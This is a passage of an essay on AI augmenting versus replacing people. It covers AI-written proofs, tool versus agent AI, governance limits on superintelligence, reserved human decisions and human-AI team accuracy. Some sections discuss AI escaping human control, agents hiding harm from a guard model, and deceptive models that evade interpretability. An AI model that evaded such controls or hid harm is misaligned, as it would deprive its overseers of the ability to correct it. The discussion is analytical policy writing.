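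The letter is mainly about who directs the AI. A woman whose personal superintelligence writes her novel, plans her mother's birthday and does her job still makes the decisions, but she may understand no more than she did before. Zuckerberg could answer that she is free to ask for lessons instead, but his company sells advertising and earns more when people spend longer on its products, whether or not they learn anything.

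Meta has since followed part of the plan. The letter described smart glasses as a main way of using personal superintelligence, and in September 2025 Meta began selling glasses with a display in the lens. Zuckerberg's account of work inside Meta is closer to the accountants' case. He told investors in January 2026 that individual, very talented people were starting to finish projects that used to need big teams. Those employees can do much more than before, but the letter included no plan for the rest of the team.

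Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He wants very capable AI that always serves people and works within limits, with systems built for particular problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He rejects an unbounded, highly autonomous system. His proposal is more specific than Zuckerberg's letter because it restricts what Microsoft would build. In December he said the company would stop developing any system that might escape its control.

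But limits on autonomy don't by themselves protect anyone's job. In February 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that within twelve to eighteen months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants and other office workers do at a computer. An AI that only did accounts and always obeyed could meet the limits in his essay and still put accountants out of work. Microsoft also stands to profit from the more general systems that OpenAI's charter describes, because it held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring.

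### Teaching people what AI has learned

AI could also extend human understanding by teaching people things that only AI has discovered. The best evidence for this comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. Its knowledge is stored in millions of numbers, and nobody had put it in a form that players could study.

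Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in the long list of internal values that AlphaZero computes for each position it examines. They compared the values for lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those for lines it rejected, and searched for a simple direction that separated them. Each such direction was a candidate concept. They then discarded most of the candidates. They tried to teach each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero with example positions, and dropped it if the weaker program didn't learn. They also dropped concepts that a model of human games could represent equally well, because people probably knew those already.

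Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first solved positions that illustrated them, which gave a baseline. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations in such positions. Finally they solved new positions based on the same concepts, and all four beat their baseline scores. They had no verbal definitions, so they had to infer each concept from examples.

Four players is a very small sample, and they may have improved partly because they got used to the type of puzzle. The researchers also counted a move as correct when it matched AlphaZero's, so the results don't show that the players went on to win more games. But the experiment only had to show that such learning is possible. If AlphaZero's knowledge were beyond human grasp, even the strongest players in the world should not have been able to learn it from a few examples.

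Chess is an easy case in some ways, since the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on who has won. Been Kim, who worked on the chess experiment, has since studied how language models might explain themselves. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim argue that people and models need new words for concepts that human languages lack. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues go further and propose that a model should work out what its user does and doesn't know, and use this to help her understand it as they talk. For example, if a doctor asked why the model suggested a rare disease, it would begin with the symptom she had misread.

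The proposal depends on the model's cooperation, so Kim and colleagues don't recommend it for catching a model that deceives people. Even an honest model could give an explanation that satisfies the doctor without making her better at diagnosis. The chess experiment checked for this by testing players on positions they hadn't seen, and a hospital could test doctors on new cases in the same way.

### Proofs that nobody understands

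Mathematicians already have to decide how much they value understanding, because AI has begun to solve their problems faster than they can read the solutions. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and carries a $1 million prize. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

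Some of the results may be very important. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had found one of them, on the Riemann hypothesis, would instantly deserve a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Others were wrong, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and corrected more later. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but worries about serious errors among those that no computer has checked.

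Even a computer-checked proof needs a human reader, because someone has to confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer has checked only the Lean proof, which the paper doesn't explain.

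A correct proof that nobody understands still has some value, because people learn from it what is true. In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any program can solve a certain kind of problem. Computer scientists have often relied on that hypothesis in their reasoning. If the disproof is right, they can stop relying on the hypothesis without understanding any of the argument, although they may not learn how to write a faster program.

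Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, think this leaves out most of what a proof is for. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a useful target because nobody could solve it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then simplified those ideas over many years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI company that wants to show off its model needs only the solution. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas similarly calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue.

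Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, refused to sign. He agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube, and that the same holds for all higher powers. He failed, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between successive cubes, which later helped him understand a part of algebra much better. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the idea that understanding is the right goal for every mathematician. Some, including him, want understanding largely because it helps them solve problems, while others care about problems because they lead to understanding. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds of mathematician.

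Gowers's objection shows that the medallists can't speak for all mathematicians, but it is little comfort to someone whose problem AI has already solved. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends AI proofs more directly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), arguing that mathematicians already accept results too large for any one of them to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages written by many people over decades. Nguyen writes that it may likewise take a village of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces. The comparison is fair about size, but every page of the classification had an author who could answer questions about it, while an AI-written proof may start with no such person for any of its pages.

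Some of the difficulty is bad writing. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a solution to one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI junk, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he looked at credited other mathematicians better than before (Infobae). OpenAI has promised clearer papers and money for workshops on understanding the main results. With the first release, it published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results.

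Clearer papers would answer an objection based on AI's performance, but not the objection of Peter Scholze, who signed the medallists' declaration. He holds that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, and he thinks about his own ideas without AI, as he explains in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. An excellent explanation would give him the understanding but not the years of work through which people learn to have such ideas. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares AI proofs to being dropped by air on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it (Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*). That difference is decisive for a climber, but someone who needs a weather station on the summit would take the helicopter.

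In June, Tao proposed a division of labour close to Licklider's. In what he calls "big mathematics", large groups of people and machines would split up a problem, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Willison (2026) quotes. By October, OpenAI's model was solving whole problems. Several mathematicians suspected that it had also generated some of the questions, but OpenAI did not confirm this when Scientific American asked.

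The release also shows why it matters whose work is counted. A physicist who needs one of the new theorems can now do something she couldn't do before. But Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, said that the manuscripts had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Nguyen's village would need those mathematicians, and if they leave the field because a model has solved their problems, fewer people will be able to read the model's next proof.

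## The case for limits on what is built and what is handed over

The Fields medallists objected after OpenAI's model had already solved the problems. Other critics want people to set limits sooner, while they still have a choice. Some would limit what companies build, because they think a capable enough AI acting on its own would be dangerous whoever owned it. Others would limit what people hand over, because they think some decisions belong to people even if a harmless machine would decide better. A person can hold one of these views without the other. For example, a judge might not fear superintelligence but still refuse to let software pass sentence.

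### Tools instead of agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AGI. He agreed that an AGI acting on its own would be dangerous, but thought nobody needed to build one. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits him with the term "tool AI". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one. The user drives and can ask for another route.

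Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can always choose to build the tool. He thought such a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about.

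Nobody could check a ten-thousand-step plan for ending a pandemic at a glance, the way a driver can check that a route avoids the motorway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied to Karnofsky that a tool used on such a problem would have to pick a few plans out of a vast number, and people would depend on how it picked. The tool's summary might also leave out the one drawback that mattered to them.

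Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to imagining superintelligence as a single mind with its own goals. He expected developers to produce many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence without any single system pursuing a long-term goal. People could also use one service to check another. For example, one could design a bridge and a second, trained separately, could look for faults before the city's engineer approved the design.

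Drexler's proposal limits AI's autonomy, but the AI services he describes could still take over every job in the economy. The proposal would therefore reassure someone who fears losing control of AI but not someone who fears losing her job to it.

### Why tools may become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI is unstable, for an economic reason and a technical one.

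The economic reason is that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to get there, and would often rather not drive. People are also slow, so a share-trading firm that waits for a person to approve each decision will lose to a rival that doesn't. Mechanize's founders make much the same argument about jobs.

The technical reason is that acting helps a system learn. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best players of the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games, which made it as good as a professional. It surpassed people only after playing against itself, which let it try moves no person had played and learn from the results. Gwern also argues that an agent can always decline to act and only give answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

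The logical argument assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has learned when to stop acting. People who want tools doubt that assumption. The technical argument covers many choices that a system makes inside its own calculations, such as which part of an X-ray to examine more closely. A tool could make all of those choices and still leave a surgeon to decide whether to operate. Gwern would reply that no sharp line separates a program from its surroundings. Google Maps only gives advice, yet it changes the traffic because so many drivers follow it. That is true, but each driver can still ignore the advice.

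The economic argument has held up better. Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default, and Drexler thought narrow tools would win commercially. Instead, companies gave their chatbots the ability to browse, write code and pay for things.

Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the commercial pressure would remain. Anyone who wants tools instead therefore has to change the law or design something that makes agents less dangerous.

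### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes changing the law because he thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has considerable autonomy but can only drive. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and may be very intelligent, but it does nothing until someone asks. Aguirre thinks people can govern systems like these, although some will be disruptive. A system that matched the most capable people on all three properties could replace workers outright, and could pursue a goal in ways its makers hadn't foreseen and couldn't stop.

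He doesn't think that making AI obedient would solve the problem. His reasoning can be put as a dilemma:

1. A superintelligence would either obey some person or organisation completely, or it wouldn't.
2. If it did, whoever commanded it could gain more power than anyone else could check.
3. If it didn't, people would have lost control of it.
4. So nobody should build one until people know how to govern it.

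The third step needs more support. Aguirre treats ChatGPT's refusal to help someone mix a poison as an early, perhaps harmless, sign of what AI outside human control would be like. But a pharmacist who refuses to sell poison is still under control, because her employer can dismiss her and a court can overrule her. Similarly, whether an AI system is under control depends on whether people can still correct it or switch it off after it refuses. Aguirre has a separate reason to doubt that people could do this with a superintelligence, since it might work hundreds of times faster than they do and they couldn't follow its reasoning.

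Aguirre proposes four measures. Developers would report how much computing power they use to train and run their models. Governments would cap both amounts. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from such claims. Regulators would demand more proof of safety for riskier systems. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

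Strict liability directly addresses Gwern's economic argument, since an agent that earns more than a tool may still be a worse product if its maker has to pay for everything that goes wrong. The caps on computing power look less durable because engineers keep getting more out of the same amount. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable models every year unless governments kept lowering it.

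Companies could also assemble a dangerous system from permitted parts. Aguirre expects people to combine tools into larger systems that stay under human oversight. But a firm could connect a planning tool to a coding tool and a payment tool, and let the planner use the other two without human approval. The combined system might have all three properties even though no single part does. Regulators would therefore have to inspect what companies assemble as well as the models they train.

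In the conclusion to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests holding AI's general capability at about the human level, and going further only with strong safety guarantees and after a worldwide discussion. A seventy-year-old with heart failure might reply that she can't wait for that discussion to finish. Aguirre answers that AI tools can find most of the cures without AGI. If he is right, limits would do her little harm, but Gwern's technical argument gives some reason to think that tools would be slower.

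### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, has proposed a different design with Cohen and other colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. If a doctor asked why a patient's liver was failing, the system might report how likely each possible cause was, such as a drug, an infection or alcohol.

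Companies often train chatbots on which answers people prefer, so a chatbot can learn to give answers that please its users even when they are false. Scientist AI's training would reward only accurate probabilities, regardless of how people then used them. Scientist AI would also treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone had written it, and would have to assess separately whether the sentence was true.

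Someone could still turn this system into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to make money, having ordinary software carry out that action, and asking again. That would restore the second step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out.

Bengio expects other developers to build agents anyway, and wants to use Scientist AI to guard against them. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit people had set. This would let companies keep much of what makes agents useful, so it fits Gwern's view of the market better than building only tools would. But somebody would have to define serious harm. Most people would want the guard to block an action likely to kill someone, but they might disagree about one that would put three thousand people out of work.

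The guard would also need to recognise harm that a very capable agent had hidden, so Bengio has said it must be at least as smart as the agent. That will be expensive. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to develop the idea, began with about $30 million, while by Aguirre's count companies were investing hundreds of billions a year in more powerful AI. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. In January 2026 he told Fortune that the research had made him much more optimistic about avoiding AI's worst risks. This is encouraging, but it is a founder's opinion of his own project, not a test of the guard.

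### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg reported it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bengio was among the first to sign. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

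The signatories come from an unusually wide range of politics and professions. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who argue for pro-worker AI, also signed. In a poll the institute published at the same time, most Americans agreed with the first condition.

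The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000 signatures. The total later reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō. Most signatories must be members of the public, so the total is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* places the statement in a series that began in March 2023, when the same institute asked AI developers to pause for six months. The new demand has no end date, only the two conditions. Better safety research could meet the first, but the second depends on public support. If scientists proved that a superintelligence was safe and the public still didn't want it, the prohibition would remain.

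The signatories also disagree about the long-term goal. Bengio wrote that he wants people "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which treats the prohibition as temporary. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far". Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A government that tried to turn the statement into law would have to choose between these views.

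A ban would also need a definition of superintelligence. The statement covers AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform everyone at "most" of them. A system that beat every person at 60% of cognitive tasks would be illegal only under Hardin's definition.

### Things computers ought not to do

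A ban on superintelligence would still let companies sell software that sentences criminals or comforts the dying. Rules that reserve such jobs for people might achieve little if a superintelligence advised those people. Aguirre thinks the word "advice" is misleading when the person receiving it can't understand the reasons for it, or know whether the adviser could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite. A general who had to accept such advice within seconds would no longer be making the decision, even if he formally remained in command.

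The best-known argument for reserving some jobs for people predates these proposals. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists hoped such programs could one day treat patients. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not they can.

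He gave two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first was that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody knew how to make them wise. The word "now" makes this objection performance-based, so it would no longer apply to a computer that was wise enough. The second, a principle-based objection, was that a computer should never replace a person in a role that involves respect, understanding and love.

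John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that people couldn't tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it was obscene even to ask. McCarthy complained in a review that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. He had a point, because someone who wants to forbid a useful machine needs to explain what is wrong with it. People once found it disgusting to dissect corpses, and medicine would be worse if disgust had stopped them.

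The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a document on AI and human intelligence, gives fuller reasons for limits. Its central claim is that only a person is a moral agent, who acts freely, follows a conscience and accepts the consequences. It quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine can make a technical choice but human beings can decide in their hearts. Weizenbaum had drawn much the same distinction with the words reversed. He thought computers could decide but only people could choose.

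The document's practical conclusions vary in strength. The Vatican says doctors should never delegate treatment decisions to AI. It urges only caution about delegating to "social scoring" algorithms, which rate people by their past behaviour, but it firmly rejects using someone's past to deny them a chance to change. It accepts AI as an aid to teachers and office workers. It also welcomes AI that helps people form friendships with one another, but not AI that replaces friends.

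Pope Leo XIV gave the subject more weight with an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal document. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers.

### Europe's rules on automated decisions

The European Union has turned a narrower version of this idea into law. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is an example. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented to it, or if a law authorises it. In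 the first two cases, she can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" could let a company escape the rule by paying a clerk to approve whatever the software recommends. To prevent this, European regulators advise that a person's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court closed another gap in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it.

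EU legislators went further for courts, writing in the introductory text of the AI Act (2024) that AI may support judges but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

Article 22 gives the person affected a right that she can waive, whereas the Vatican's rule binds the doctor even if the patient would rather have the AI.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

Three reasons for reserving a decision for people recur in these texts: accountability, respect for the person judged and the value of human relationships. These reasons are easy to accept while machines make more mistakes than people do, so they should be tested against cases in which the machine does better.

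Suppose an AI that sorts emergency patients overlooks fewer urgent cases than nurses do. Keeping the nurses in charge would then harm patients, as it did with the radiologist who overruled a better AI. Accountability doesn't require keeping them in charge, because a hospital can answer for a death even though software can't. The hospital's medical director could choose the system, set its rules, check its results every month and lose her job if she ignored a problem. Hospitals already manage their blood-testing machines this way.

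The Vatican's own text partly supports this arrangement, because it states that people who use AI for a task are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. If people remain responsible for what they delegate, accountability alone can't explain why a doctor must never delegate a treatment decision.

Requiring a nurse's approval in every case could also backfire. If she almost always agrees with the AI, she takes responsibility for decisions she isn't really making. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. If the nurse often disagrees, her responsibility is real, but more patients may die.

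Accountability rules out systems that nobody can question. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, received a six-year sentence after the judge had seen a computer-generated score of his risk of reoffending. The company that made the software kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges may consider such scores as long as the scores don't determine the outcome. Loomis could appeal, but because the method was secret, he couldn't show that the score was wrong. He would have had the same problem with a more accurate score unless the company disclosed its method.

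### Respect for the person judged

Few people would feel insulted if an AI sorted them by pulse and oxygen level, because triage doesn't judge anyone's character the way a criminal sentence does. A judge tells a man, on behalf of society, that he has done wrong and how he will be punished. It may matter to him that the judge has listened to him and could have been in his place. The Vatican adds that treating a person as a set of data leaves out mercy and the hope that he might change.

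There is some evidence that leaving decisions to people can cause harm, although it comes from bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used data on hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City. It estimated that an algorithm could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants before trial with no more missed court dates. The algorithm was not used to decide real cases, and the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. But even if the true figure were half as large, many people would have been in jail only because a person made the decision, and it would be hard to justify that as a way of respecting them.

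This makes the argument much weaker for bail decisions, where the judge mainly has to predict what someone will do. Sentencing also involves deciding how much blame a person deserves, and no later event shows whether the judge got that right. An AI could therefore be better at predicting who will reoffend without being better at sentencing as a whole. A court could use its predictions and still leave the judgement of blame to a person.

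Human judges don't always show respect either. A judge who spends four minutes on a case and gives a longer sentence because "people like you come back" has treated the defendant as a set of data. The defendant seems to be owed a hearing in which his own reasons could change the result. If so, perhaps he should be able to give up that hearing, as Article 22 allows, and choose a machine he expects to be fairer. But victims and the public also have an interest in the sentence. Some of them may think a community has to condemn crimes itself, and the defendant can't waive that on their behalf.

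Someone who insists on a human judge however well the AI performs has to accept more crimes that better predictions would have prevented. Many people might accept one extra assault a year to keep human judges, but not ten thousand. If so, their principle has a limit, and whether they would still insist on a human judge depends heavily on how much better the AI is.

### What only a person can give

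The third ground differs from the others because the person doing the task is part of what people want. When a woman visits her dying brother, he wants his sister there, not the most accurate words of comfort anyone could produce. A machine that did better on every measurable aspect of the visit would still not be a substitute for her, so evidence about performance has little bearing on this ground.

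This gives little reason to keep triage or sentencing in human hands, though. A patient with chest pain may want someone to sit with her and explain what is happening, but that person doesn't have to decide the order of the queue. If an AI did the sorting, the nurse might have more time to sit with her. The Vatican fears the opposite, that hospitals will leave patients alone with machines and make illness lonelier. The outcome depends on whether the hospital uses the time saved to care for patients or to cut staff.

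The hardest case for Weizenbaum is someone who has no one, such as a widower living alone who may have to choose between talking to a program at night and talking to nobody. He may already know that, as the Vatican points out, AI can only simulate empathy. The program harms him if it crowds out people he could have met, but if there is nobody to crowd out, forbidding it would take away some comfort without giving him company. The worth of human relationships is a good reason to make sure he has visitors, but a poor reason to ban the program while he has none.

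## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

Keeping a nurse in charge of triage harms patients only if she makes the AI's decisions worse. If she makes them better, the hospital can have both accuracy and human control. If she adds nothing, the hospital pays for her time without getting better care, so keeping her in charge needs a reason other than quality. More generally, if people don't improve on AI's decisions, supporters of augmentation could still appeal to workers' bargaining power, the value of understanding or public trust, but they couldn't claim that it gets better results.

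A hospital that could use an AI alone needs to know whether a nurse and the AI together do better than the AI alone, not just whether people do better with AI than without it.

### When a person improves the result

Suppose an AI answers questions, each answer is right or wrong, and a person can change any of them. The AI is right with probability *a*. The person corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right answers. Then:

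joint accuracy = *a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *d*

The person improves on the AI only if she fixes more answers than she spoils, which means that (1 − *a*) × *d* must be larger than *a* × *f*. Rearranging gives the condition:

*d* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

A person who corrects 30% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers would improve on the AI's accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 86% of the time. If the AI is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, she fixes 90 answers and spoils 35, which raises accuracy from 70% to 75.5%. If the AI is right on 900, she fixes 30 and spoils 45, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. She is just as skilled in both cases, but the better AI leaves her fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. To improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time, a person would have to be more than 99 times as likely to correct an error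 as to spoil a right answer.

The example assumes that *d* and *f* stay fixed as the AI improves, which may be wrong. The remaining errors could be harder to spot, and people who rely on AI may lose the skill to spot them, so *d* could fall. But people might also learn to overrule a better AI less often, which would lower *f*.

The formula also assumes that the AI would do equally well without the person, which is false if she gives it information or asks it better questions. It treats all errors as equally bad, and it doesn't fit numerical estimates, where the best answer may lie between two wrong ones. If an AI values a house at $400,000, an estate agent values it at $500,000 and it sells for $450,000, the average of their estimates is exactly right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the related point that a team can reach an answer that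 neither member proposed.

Finally, the formula assumes that the person checks every answer with the same success. Suppose the AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 questions flags 200 of its answers as uncertain, and 120 of those are right. If the person checks only the flagged answers, she corrects 24 wrong ones and changes 6 right ones to wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91.8%, whereas checking everything would have cut it to 88.5%. So a person can still improve on a very accurate AI if someone or something can tell which answers she should check.

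### Human-computer teams in chess

In 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a chess program. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed any mixture of people and computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one of these tournaments, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were much weaker players but very good at working out which program to trust in each position.

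That advantage didn't last. As the programs improved, players who overruled them were increasingly likely to be wrong. Large freestyle tournaments became rare in the 2010s. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so players have little chance to show that they add anything to the programs.

It is unusually hard for people to help a chess program, because the program has all the relevant information. A doctor working with AI, however, may know something about her patient that isn't in the records.

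### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set yielded 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. If exam marks have a typical spread of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

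On average, teams of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the team scored 0.46 higher than people alone, but when the AI was better, the team scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

In one of the experiments, an AI identified 73% of bird pictures correctly and people identified 81%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 55%, and together they got 69%. To do at least as well as an AI that is right 73% of the time, people working with it have to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct its errors as to spoil its right answers. They managed this with birds but not with reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

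The type of task mattered too. Teams scored 0.27 below the better of the person and the AI working alone when choosing between fixed options, but 0.19 above it when creating something, such as a text or an image. With only 34 comparisons for creative tasks, that gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work is easier to divide. A writer can decide what to say and let the AI fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

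Most of these experiments used simple classifiers, not chatbots. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 American doctors in late 2023. They randomly assigned half the doctors to use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources, such as medical reference sites. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Graders scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis without knowing which group each doctor was in.

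The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors using GPT-4 may have scored lower than GPT-4 alone because they wrote worse prompts, since the researchers had refined their own prompt for the GPT-4-only test. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial didn't test this or any other explanation. The 92% is also uncertain, because it comes from only three runs on the same six cases.

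GPT-4 did help doctors with questions about how to manage a patient's care, which often have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those who used it scored higher than those who didn't.

### The pattern with newer models

The pattern has mostly held. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the old one. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone.

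Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to 0.20. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage as a "sanity check". They accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

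A study of skin doctors shows how people working with AI can fall short. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that cites medical sources and is built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout model, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse.

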